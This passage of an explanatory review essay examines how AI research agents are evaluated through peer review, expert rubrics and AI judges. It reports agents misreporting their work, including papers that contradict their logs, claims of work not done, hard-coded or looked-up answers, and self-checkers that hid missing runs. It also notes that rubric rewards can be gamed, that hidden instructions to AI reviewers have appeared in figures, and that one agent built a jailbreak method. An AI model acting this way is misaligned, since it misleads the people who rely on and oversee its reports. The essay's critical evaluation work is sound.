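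Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model and covered only prompting research, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can propose. The reviewers' habit of assuming success depends less on the model and may well persist.

### Blind peer review as a test of agents

Peer review avoids the problem of unfinished ideas, because reviewers see a complete paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the 2026 *Nature* paper on the AI Scientist, describes submission to blind review as perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of such a system.

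There is a good case for testing agents through peer review. Unlike the graders in the shadow evaluations, reviewers have no rival paper on the same question. They use the same form and threshold for human work, so an agent's score can be compared with those of human papers. The agent can also choose its own question, which the shadow evaluations did not test, as the *Nature* news story republished by Huxiu notes. Acceptances also carry weight with other researchers. In *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) cite acceptances at ICLR and ACL as evidence that AI systems can make discoveries independently, even though their own argument is about what such systems lack.

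However, the blinding is often incomplete. The organisers of the workshop that reviewed AI Scientist-v2's papers told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, and let them decline to review such papers. The reviewers who stayed may have been friendlier to AI than average, though some may have marked down papers they suspected were AI-generated. Reviewers may also use AI to write their reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected AI of writing some of the reviews of his submission to ICLR 2026.

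The workshop's standard was also fairly low. It accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three typical papers would have been accepted, but only one of AI Scientist-v2's three was. That paper's scores of 6, 7 and 6 put it in the top 45% of submissions. It also suited the workshop's theme of negative results, because it was about a method that failed.

Even this acceptance was provisional. The developers had agreed to withdraw any successful paper, so the organisers never made a final decision. According to the *Nature* paper, the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could still have rejected it. The company's own researchers concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

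### How many attempts lie behind an acceptance?

Suppose each of an agent's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, and a developer submits twenty. If the decisions are independent, the chance that reviewers reject all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The developer has about an 88% chance of getting at least one acceptance to announce, even though reviewers would reject 90% of the agent's papers on average. NeurIPS committees disagreed about so many papers that even the same paper, submitted repeatedly, would have a fair chance of eventually being accepted.

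Readers can learn much less from an acceptance when they don't know how many papers the agent submitted. Suppose each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance if it comes from one agent and a 50% chance if it comes from a better one. If each agent submits one paper, the better agent is five times as likely to have a paper accepted. If each submits twenty and its developer announces any success, the better agent is almost certain to produce an announcement, but the weaker one has an 88% chance, so the better agent is only about 1.1 times as likely to produce one.

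Yamada and colleagues disclosed their AI Scientist-v2 submissions and say they tried no other venue. Most of the selection happened before submission. The system generated about 40 ideas, and people chose three. It then ran each of these several times, and people picked the best manuscript from each set of runs. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives peer review, not how often it does so. They add that the same three papers would have existed without the filtering, but submitting everything would have raised the total cost.

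That is a fair defence of the narrow claim. But choosing which ideas and drafts deserve attention is a large part of research judgement, and people made those choices here, so the system and its human selectors share credit for the success.

Zochi, a research agent from the company Intology, passed a more selective review in 2025, when ACL, a leading NLP conference, accepted its paper for the main proceedings. ACL had accepted only 21.3% of submissions the year before. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* says that the final meta-review score of 4 put the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions, and that the company submitted only one paper. This is stronger evidence than a workshop acceptance, but people contributed more to the paper. Intology's staff made the figures, checked all the results and code, corrected writing errors and wrote the reply to reviewers. An earlier version had already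 been reviewed at an ICLR workshop. Intology says it submitted this paper because it considered the contribution valuable enough, but doesn't say how many others it had to choose from.

The subject may have helped too. Zochi developed a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules, and it succeeded against GPT-4 97% of the time. An agent can try to raise a success rate, so the project was closer to a verifiable task than many open-ended questions.

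Even with full disclosure, numbers this small allow little comparison. In *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, Buntz (2025) reports that Autoscience compared Carl's three workshop acceptances from four submissions with Sakana AI's one from three. If both agents were equally good, a gap at least that large in Carl's favour would occur by chance more than a third of the time. One acceptance in three is consistent with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

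A more informative test would take a random sample of an agent's finished papers, mix them with human ones, and publish every score. Conferences are a poor place for this because their reviewers are volunteers. Sakana AI submitted only three papers partly to limit the burden on them. Si and colleagues kept their projects out of the conference system for the same reason and paid their reviewers $50 per review. At that rate, four blind reviews for each of twenty agent papers would cost $4,000, and reviewing twenty human papers for comparison would cost another $4,000.

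## Do checklists written by experts make grading more reliable?

Without a rubric, a grader has to decide both what a good answer should contain and whether the paper contains it, and experts can disagree about either. When an expert writes a rubric, they decide what a good answer should contain before the agent starts work. Graders then check the paper against the same list, which leaves less room for their own tastes, so their scores should be closer together.

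### Turning a vague standard into items

A checklist item is only useful if two people checking it would look for the same thing. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for "deep research" agents, which search the web and write up what they find. The paper illustrates the point with a question about whether social media has done more good than harm. The first draft of one item read "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" The writer revised the list with a second person, and a third made the last changes. The final version required the report to identify at least five areas of society, such as mental health, relationships or the economy.

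The number five makes the item easy to check, but it is arbitrary. A report that mentions five areas in passing may score higher on this item than one that covers four very well.

The full benchmark has 101 questions and 2,593 items. People wrote all the items without AI drafts, because reviewers who only correct a draft may accept its framing. The writers had a strong technical background and chose topics they knew, but they were not specialists in each topic.

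### From items to a total

The simplest overall score is the share of items passed, but many designers give some items more weight than others. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's core contributions. It divides into a branch for each contribution, and the branches keep dividing until they end in pass-or-fail items. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these items, each small enough for an expert to check in less than 15 minutes. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

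Suppose a paper makes two contributions, weighted 3 and 1. If an agent earns half the credit for the first and all of it for the second, its score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%. The number of items under each contribution doesn't affect its weight, so describing a contribution with 200 items instead of ten doesn't make it count for more.

*PaperBench* has three types of item, which check whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, and whether the results match the paper. Matching results would be enough to establish a replication, but Starace and colleagues included the other two types so that partial progress would count. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 scored 24% on the full rubric and 43% on a cheaper version that checks only whether the code looks correct. o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48. Later papers, such as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?*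 (2025), have used the cheaper version, so readers need to check which version a *PaperBench* score refers to.

Weights can also be negative. In the social media example, a report earns 5 points for covering five areas and 3 for discussing regulation, and loses 4 for making sweeping claims without citations. Suppose a report covers the areas, ignores regulation and supports only some of its sweeping claims with citations. If graders can give half marks, it scores 5 + 0 − 2 = 3. If they can only answer yes or no, the partial fault counts as no fault and the report scores 5. Sharma and colleagues found that even the leading agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average.

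A percentage like that doesn't show whether the work is usable. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models on Epoch's own work, using the standards the research group applies to its employees. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), this test, called the Epoch Automation Reports, covered six models and 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average, but Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it.

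They also suspect that the models earned many of their points on the easier items. Models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget (a limit on how much text they could produce), and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A rubric could still give this work credit for a clear finding and a tidy chart, even though the experiment was broken. Newer models still fall short. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard.

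### How a pass threshold changes the result

Instead of reporting a percentage, an evaluator can set a threshold and count the outputs that reach it. Small differences in the threshold matter a great deal when a rubric is long. Suppose a rubric has 30 items and an agent has the same independent chance of passing each one:

| Chance of passing each item | Chance of passing all 30 | Chance of passing at least 27 |
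|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.5% | 27% |
| 90% | 4% | 65% |
| 97% | 40% | 99% |

Real checklist items are not independent, since one broken experiment can make an agent fail several at once, but the pattern is similar. Under the strict rule, a good agent and a mediocre one can both score close to zero.

A strict rule also magnifies small inconsistencies in grading, because a single changed answer can change the verdict. Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 52 submissions four times each. It gave the same answer all four times on 93% of the items about integrity, but reached the same overall verdict on integrity for only 69% of the submissions.

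### Into the Unknown: fifteen directions and 135 papers

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues set 15 follow-up directions supplied by ten scientists in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published work on any of these directions.

Claude Opus 5 turned each direction and the scientist's conditions for success into a task description and two rubrics. The scientists then reviewed the drafts line by line and made 112 edits. One draft required a new method to beat existing ones on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version required the new method to match the existing methods' final accuracy on at least four of the five, with at most half as many measurements on each. Other edits corrected scientific details, such as which chemical elements a dataset contains.

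That is about seven edits per direction. It could mean that most of the draft was right, or that the scientists accepted wording they would not have chosen themselves, the risk Sharma and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The rubrics cover three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims, and its numbers can be traced to the logs.
- **Completeness:** the paper, code and records include everything that the task requires.
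- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's own conditions for success.

The task description listed all of these conditions, so the agents did not have to guess what the graders wanted. They also had the original paper with its code and data, internet access and no time limit. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every direction, for a total of 135 submissions. An AI judge graded each submission four times, and an item passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

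Lee and colleagues report the results under two thresholds. Out of 135 submissions, the numbers that passed were:

| Condition | Every item passed | At least 90% of items passed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 21 | 31 |
| Completeness | 1 | 15 |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 12 |

No submission met all three conditions under the strict rule, which is the benchmark's main measure. Under the looser rule, at most 12 could have met them. The agents fall well short under both rules, but they differ widely in ways the strict total doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra passed 84% of the items specific to each direction, while GLM-5.3, the weakest agent, passed 44%. Astra also wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed on integrity. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other four.

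Of the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their own code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Lee and colleagues call these submissions "not honest", which seems too strong for some of them, since a mismatch between paper and code can come from carelessness. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as if the agent had computed them. But readers can't rely on a paper whose numbers contradict its logs, whatever the cause.

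Some of the other failures have more to do with record-keeping than with science. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments, were missing or inadequate. A journal might well accept a paper without such a plan. But 120 submissions also broke requirements about the method, and 83 missed the scientific targets the scientists had set.

The bar is very high because an item passes only if it gets its highest rating. A modest gain may therefore count as a failure where the scientist hoped for a substantial one. Lee and colleagues tested only agents, so nobody knows how many good human follow-ups would pass every item. *PaperBench* is a reason not to assume that most would. On three of its papers, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work. Starace and colleagues don't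 expect even the original authors' code to get a perfect score, because it is often incomplete or has bugs.

To find out why the agents fell short despite knowing the conditions, Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions in two settings, but its launch script included only one setting. It then wrote a checker that took the list of expected runs from the same script, so the checker reported all 41 runs complete and the agent never noticed that four planned experiments were missing. In 34 logs, an agent saw that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution when it could have tried again. In 21, it replaced the required work with something easier. More time did not seem to help, since the same agent did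 no better on the papers it had worked on for longer.

### Did the scientists find the same faults afterwards?

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics covered the criticisms the scientists made after seeing the results. They gave each original paper's author three follow-ups, one each by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order and without naming the models. The scientists answered three questions about each follow-up. The team split the answers into separate criticisms and checked whether any rubric item covered each one and, if so, whether the AI judge had reached the same verdict as the scientist.

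| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Same verdict, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal of the direction? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would you raise as a reviewer? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it near your original paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

These percentages are averages across papers, so a paper with two criticisms counts as much as one with ten. If every criticism counts equally instead, the result for the last question is worse. Grading by rubric identified 104 of the 133 major weaknesses (78%), but only 35 of the 73 criticisms about quality and impact (48%). The rubrics missed a larger share of the criticisms on papers that the scientists criticized more.

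One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story" and don't guide the reader through the findings. It is hard to see what yes-or-no item would catch that. Another said that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The rubric had two relevant items, one on whether the method's motivation was grounded in the literature and one on how seriously the paper engaged with that literature. The AI judge passed both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with many others. Those comparisons, which the scientist did not dispute, did not explain why the new method took the form it did.

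The same scientists set the conditions and later reviewed the papers, so the high coverage figures show only that scientists can foresee most of their own complaints. A colleague from a rival school might have raised different ones. The comparison also starts from the scientists' criticisms, and a judge that failed every item would have agreed with all of those, so it can't measure how often the rubric penalises work that an expert would consider sound. A better test would include some papers that the scientists thought were good, but the agents had not produced any that met the conditions.

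### Do specific items bring graders closer together?

The best evidence that specific items improve agreement comes from financial analysis. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built rubrics from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. The team sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and looked for questions that analysts repeatedly ask within each type. One question about oil producers is which capabilities give the company an advantage over its rivals, and whether the advantage will last. The team then broke each question into yes-or-no checkpoints, such as whether the report names comparable companies.

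Two AI judges applied these checkpoints to 989 reports written by AI agents. They agreed on 85% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.71. The same judges also looked for ten general flaws in the arguments, using definitions that left them to decide, for example, when a claim was "overstated". The median kappa for these flaws was only 0.16.

Some of that gap has other causes. Most of the flaws were fairly rare, which tends to lower kappa, and one judge ran with less reasoning effort when looking for flaws. But a gap this large suggests it is much easier to agree on whether something is present than on whether an argument is good. For this reason, Wang and colleagues score completeness separately and don't combine it with the judgements about validity.

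RAND also found that a rubric-based method reduced the errors of AI graders by 9 to 25 percentage points on open-ended tasks such as marking essays. Neither result is about human experts, or about research that involves experiments. A direct test would have several experts grade the same agent papers, some using a rubric and some not, and compare how closely the experts within each group agreed.

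### How much depends on the choice of items?

Graders can agree perfectly when using a checklist that happens to favour one agent. Wang and colleagues estimated how much the choice of items matters by rescoring the agents with fewer questions. The median expert report covers only 54% of the questions that analysts ask in reports of its type, so a rubric drawn from a single report would typically leave out almost half of them.

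They first kept only the questions covered by the report that each task came from. Scores rose by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for a random selection of the same number of questions. The top agent changed on 50% of the tasks, compared with 45% for random selections. Most of the instability on single tasks therefore comes from having fewer questions, rather than from which expert chose them. Many of the ten agents also had similar scores, with third and seventh place only 1.5 points apart under one judge.

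The choice of expert affects the ranking across all tasks more clearly. When the team drew one expert report at random for each type and kept only its questions, the overall leader changed in 24% of draws, compared with 7% when the same number of questions was chosen at random. With three reports per type, the leader never changed, and with ten, the full ranking barely changed.

An evaluator who wants a stable ranking should therefore collect conditions from several experts and average over many tasks. *Into the Unknown* has one scientist's conditions for each of its 15 directions, so an agent's win on any single direction is weak evidence that it is the better agent. The broader finding that no agent met the bar depends less on who wrote the conditions, because the papers failed so many that changing a few would be unlikely to make them pass.

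### Objections to rubrics, and the designers' replies

Rubrics may reward whatever is easy to list, so an agent could score well by mentioning everything without explaining it. Wang and colleagues tested a crude version of this by adding irrelevant or repeated text to 30 reports, and found no detectable gain in the scores. When they deleted the passages that answered a particular question, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 under one judge and by a similar amount under the other, so the scores do depend on content. But they did not test padding that is on topic but lacks substance, which a capable agent would be more likely to write.

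Lee and colleagues largely accept the objection. They say that their rubrics check necessary conditions, and that experts still have to judge scientific merit. The rubrics can therefore rule out papers that fail, leaving experts to read only those that pass. This division of labour is sensible and saves expert time as long as most papers fail. If agents improve until many papers pass, experts will again have to do most of the grading.

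A rubric might penalise a good approach that nobody foresaw, and this worry is harder to answer. The scientists made some of their edits to prevent this. One draft item required the software setting `bzeroflag=1`. The scientist replaced it with the physical property that the setting enforces, that an isolated atom has zero energy, so that an agent could achieve this in another way. Another item asked whether a method's design drew on one narrow body of literature, and the scientist widened it to include physics, chemistry and applied mathematics. The task descriptions also specify which choices the agent is free to make.

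These edits protect new routes to the expected result but do less for unexpected results. Several directions call for a method that beats an existing one by a set margin. A paper showing convincingly that no method of that kind could reach the margin might be valuable, but it would probably fail on sufficiency. Directions about where a theory fails are safer, because a negative answer can still meet the conditions. For the others, an evaluator could let an expert overrule the rubric in writing, and could publish how often that happens.

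Developers can also train agents to satisfy a rubric, and Wang and colleagues cite work that already uses rubrics as the reward in training. An agent trained this way might learn to produce whatever the checklist can detect, such as tidy logs, without doing better research. For a related reason, Starace and colleagues hid the *PaperBench* rubrics from agents during their attempts, and they kept some papers for internal use. Lee and colleagues instead told the agents every condition, so that a failure would reflect the agent's research and not a wrong guess about the standard. They have also published their data and hope others will use the benchmark to develop better agents.

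Both policies are defensible for a first test, but a public rubric will become less informative as developers train on it. Lee and colleagues suggest turning the criticisms that scientists make after reading a paper into new items, so that the rubric covers new kinds of failure. Another option is to keep part of the rubric secret. Wang and colleagues randomly split their expert reports into two halves 200 times and ranked the agents by the questions from each half. Both halves put the same agent first in all 200 splits. An evaluator with a pool that large could publish one half and grade with the other. A growing gap between the scores on the two halves would suggest that agents were learning the published questions.

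## Can AI judges stand in for the experts?

Expert reviews are expensive. Si and colleagues paid $50 for each one. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that a journal run by AI agents handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or about four cents each. At that price, an evaluator could have every paper from every agent reviewed many times. How useful those reviews are depends on how closely they match what experts would have concluded.

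### Setting up a judge and checking it

The evaluator picks a model to act as judge and writes a prompt describing the task and the standard. The judge also gets a rubric or a scale, the paper, and sometimes the code, logs and data behind it. The prompt's wording matters a lot. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) describes training a model to write research plans, with a copy of the original model grading them. Small models often graded too leniently, so the team told the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before marking any rubric item. This made it stricter and brought its marks closer to those of a stronger model. When a judge chooses between two outputs, evaluators often run the comparison twice with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever output comes first.

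A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators may also run a judge repeatedly. *Into the Unknown*, for example, required an item to pass at least three of four gradings. If a judge wrongly passes a faulty item one time in five, at random, this rule cuts the error to less than 3%. But a judge that misreads the item the same way every time will pass it in all four gradings. Since even a judge that passed everything would agree with itself 100% of the time, the 93% self-agreement reported earlier for that study's judge is evidence only of consistency.

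To measure accuracy, the evaluator needs an outside standard, usually the marks experts give the same items without seeing the judge's answers. The evaluator then reports two error rates alongside kappa: how often the judge passes items that the experts fail, and how often it fails items that they pass.

### BIABench: one expert and twenty runs

*BIABench*, published in September 2026, tests agents on 16 tasks from published biology studies, including counting cells and tracking bacteria in microscope images. A program gives each agent an outcome score by comparing its files with the original study's results. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gives a separate process score for how the agent worked. It uses the code, logs, figures and tables the agent saved to mark each item in an expert-written rubric as pass, fail or unknown.

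Pan and colleagues asked an expert cell biologist to mark 20 runs, which covered all six agents and all 16 tasks. They first erased the judge's decisions from the files. The expert decided 1,085 of the 1,273 items and skipped the rest as undecidable or irrelevant. On the 922 items that both the expert and the judge decided, kappa was 0.67. The judge passed 27% of the items that the expert failed, but failed only 7% of those that the expert passed.

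The published figures imply that the expert passed about 74% of the items. If the expert is taken as correct, the judge therefore wrongly passed about 65 items and wrongly failed about 48. Because these errors nearly cancel, the judge's overall pass rate was only two percentage points above the expert's. The judge and the expert agreed most on whether the agent had understood its input (kappa 0.87) and least on the agent's choice of tools (0.47). Two other models matched the expert about as well as Sonnet 5 did.

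The judge and the expert agreed less closely on whole runs. Across 20 runs, the process scores calculated from the expert's marks had a correlation of 0.54 with the judge's (95% interval about 0.13 to 0.79).

### What leniency does to a leaderboard

If the expert would pass a share *p* of an agent's items, a judge with these error rates would pass

0.93*p* + 0.27(1 − *p*) = 0.27 + 0.66*p*

| Expert's pass rate | Judge's pass rate |
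|---|---|
| 90% | 86% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 20% | 40% |

The judge scores the best agents slightly too low and the worst agents much too high. Its two-point leniency in *BIABench* applies only to work of similar quality to that sample, and on much harder tasks it could be 20 points too generous. The agents stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink by a third, so an evaluator would need roughly 2.3 times as many independent items to tell two agents apart.

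The ranking of agents can change if the judge is more lenient with some than with others. Suppose two agents each deserve a 70% pass rate, but the judge passes 40% of the first agent's faulty items, because its reports are well written, and only 15% of the second's. The first agent would score 77% and the second 70%. Twenty runs divided among six agents are too few to rule out such a difference in leniency.

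The 7% error matters too, especially when a paper has to pass every item. If the errors are independent, a judge that wrongly fails 7% of good items would pass a flawless paper on all 30 items only 11% of the time. Some of the near-zero results under strict rules may therefore come from the judge's errors, although the agents in *Into the Unknown* also did badly under the looser rule.

Pan and colleagues avoid most of these problems by ranking agents on the outcome score alone. The two scores can rank agents differently. When all six agents ran on the same model, Agentic-J had the highest process score but the second-lowest outcome score. Errors by the judge may not explain this, because the expert's process scores did not predict outcomes either (correlation −0.03, though over only 20 runs). Over all 282 scored runs of these agents, the judge's process scores were only weakly correlated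 with outcomes (0.29, or 0.09 after excluding runs that failed almost completely).

### Stricter judges and subjective criteria

AI judges can also be too strict. In Goel and colleagues' study, 25 machine-learning experts compared pairs of research plans for 100 goals and marked the plans against rubrics, with three experts per goal. Three frontier models did the same. Each model agreed with the experts at least 89% of the time when most experts failed a rubric item, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most passed it.

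Part of the difference probably comes from the instructions. The experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The study's grading procedure for models fails an item if the relevant part of the plan breaks any of seven guidelines, such as by being vague or poorly justified. So how strictly a judge grades depends on how the evaluator sets it up, and one study's error rates don't reliably predict another's.

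The models also agreed less with each other on criteria that called for more judgement. Kappa was between about 0.57 and 0.63 on whether a plan covered everything an item asked for, but below 0.35 on whether the plan had overlooked a flaw or justified its reasoning.

Taking a majority vote among three models didn't solve the problem. The majority choice matched that of most experts 69% of the time (kappa 0.30), which was worse than the best model alone, though the margin of error on each kappa is about 0.2 either way. GPT-5-Thinking matched most experts 75% of the time (0.44) and Claude 4 Sonnet 50% of the time (0.08).

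A judge can become less accurate when developers train agents to score well with it. In one case, a small grader's scores for the agent's plans kept rising during training, but after about 120 steps a stronger judge's scores stopped keeping pace. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the small grader to score them too highly.

### Can judges find faults that researchers have planted?

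Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested judges more directly. They started with the logs and reports of agents that search the web and write up what they find. A language model then inserted one plausible fault, such as a misread source, into each and left everything else unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the fault appeared only in the altered version. The judge scored each version separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

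None of the 14 models did well. The best scores were 45.7% for faults in reasoning, 54.5% for faults in tool use, and 47.5% for faults in the final report. A judge that picked a winner by tossing a coin would score 50%, but a lower score does not necessarily mean that a judge preferred the damaged work, because a tie counts as a miss. Two models scored 0% on reasoning, most likely because they gave both versions the same score nearly every time. So the judges often missed the damage, which is a serious weakness in a grader because a fatal error may leave the score unchanged.

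Judges did better when they graded one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success on reasoning faults rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on reports rose from 33% to 57%. An evaluator doesn't know in advance which step or passage is faulty, so the judge would have to grade all of them, which costs more. Some faults, such as drifting off topic, are also easier to notice in the whole text.

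Rubrics helped all four models tested with them find faults in reports, but had mixed effects when the models checked reasoning logs. RAND's 2026 result on marking essays is also good evidence that a rubric can improve an AI grader, but it is weaker evidence about grading research, where the decisive fault may be in a long log.

Judges do much better on faults that they can find by cross-checking. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) planted faults in structured records of research projects. An auditing agent found all 23 claims that cited a non-existent experiment and every case in two other serious categories, one of which was overclaiming. But it found only 22% of "orphan" experiments, which no claim refers to.

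### Reading the paper or running the code

An AI judge that sees only the paper has the same handicap as a human reviewer. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* measured how much this matters with a test called ResearchArena. Three agents wrote 117 computer-science papers, and an automated reviewer built at Stanford scored them from the text alone. The agents looked competitive on these scores, with Claude Code's papers averaging 5.45 out of 10 and human submissions to ICLR averaging 5.42.

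The researchers had also run the reviewer on 200 human papers with known ICLR decisions. By their reading of its reviews, it would have accepted 76% of the papers that the conference accepted and 52% of those that it rejected. Its average scores for the two groups were only 0.25 points apart, compared with 1.52 for the human reviewers. That comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. A fairer comparison is with a second human committee reviewing the same papers. At NeurIPS 2021, such a committee accepted about 49% of the papers that the first had accepted and about 15% of those it had rejected. The committees were inconsistent, but the second still separated the two groups much better than the automated reviewer did.

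*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* then had the three agents review every paper again, this time with read-only access to the code and logs. The researchers also checked the files by hand.

| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

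All the scores fell, and Claude Code's lead over Codex nearly disappeared. The second set of reviews used different models and a different form, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. The agents also reviewed their own papers. Even these stricter reviewers were too generous by human standards, and they counted honest negative results as a strength when people would not have. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference.

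Other evidence supports giving judges the files. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues in which accuracy at detecting hidden flaws rose from 53.7% with the manuscript alone to 81.5% with the files. It also cites work showing that rewording a paper without changing its content can change an AI reviewer's score. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) describes cases of researchers hiding instructions to AI reviewers in published figures.

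The most favourable evidence for AI judges comes from checks that run the code. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes 936 agents that worked for twelve weeks under 35 human laboratories. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Most of the experiments used fairly small language models so that other agents could rerun them.

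In the agents' own journal, referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. Maier reports that when the agent that edited the journal instead read the code of three waiting submissions, it took less than 15 minutes to find a serious gap between code and claims in all three. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out, and another replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

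A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data, which settled questions that reviewers might not have settled by arguing. The scripts overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). So the referees' severity ratings helped predict which criticisms would overturn the conclusion, but not reliably.

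The same study is often cited for a different finding, that AI agents' research is less novel than human work, as in the Times Higher Education headline *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026). Part of the evidence is a gap of 0.39 points on a 10-point scale, based on grades from two Gemini models that read only the text. This small gap is weak evidence by itself, because all 21 text-only judge setups tested in the study failed a basic check involving scrambled text. The study also found that, on one topic, only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark or similar contribution, compared with 90% of the human papers. That is stronger evidence, although the human papers had already passed conference review and the agents' studies had not.

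### Judging proposals

Proposals have no code to run. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 1,099 proposals from ICLR submissions, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis. Proposals were labelled sound or unsound using the original reviewers' soundness scores. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. When the prompt told them to reject anything that was not clearly strong, those rates fell to 36% and 20%.

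The average of the success rates on sound and unsound proposals was about 59% with the first prompt and 58% with the second, stricter one; guessing gives 50%. With the stricter prompt, the typical model rejected more proposals but was no better at telling sound ones from unsound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 did improve, with its average rising from 63% to 69%.

The original reviewers had seen the results, so their labels may depend on information the models lacked. To test this, Ho and colleagues had experts label 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, with one expert per proposal. The models still approved 65% of the proposals these experts considered unsound. However, they approved 91% of the sound ones, compared with 84% using the original reviewers' labels for the same proposals, so missing information explains a little of the models' poor performance.

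The models did detect gross errors. When the team rewrote 100 sound proposals so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models were less reliable on subtler flaws. A general tendency to approve proposals cannot fully explain this, because on TASTE, where a judge must choose between two proposals, the best model matched only 60% of the labels.

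Most of these tests used models from 2025 and early 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but an evaluator who wants to use one as a judge still has to test it.

### Is one expert a fair standard?

Every disagreement with an expert counts as the judge's mistake, but some will be the expert's. Suppose the biologist in the *BIABench* check wrongly failed 5% of the good items, or about 36. A judge that correctly passed nearly all of these would be marked wrong for doing so, and they could make up over half of the 65 items it supposedly passed in error. Nobody can tell without a second expert. But if the same tidy report misled both the judge and the expert, their agreement would overstate the accuracy of both.

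The majority view of several experts is a better standard, but only if the experts agree. In Goel and colleagues' study, individual experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and all three experts agreed on 33 of the 100 goals. If three people each picked that model's plan at random 70% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 37. Ties may have lowered the real number a little, but the experts seem to have agreed about which model was better overall and hardly at all about which goals were exceptions. Another panel of experts might therefore match the majority only about as well as the AI judges did, with a kappa of 0.30.

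A fairer test would have at least two experts mark the same sample, then compare the judge's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with each other. If the figures are similar, replacing one expert with the judge barely reduces consistency. But on questions where the experts barely agree, matching their level of agreement is a low standard. Planted faults and scripts avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the whole paper.

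### What to hand over

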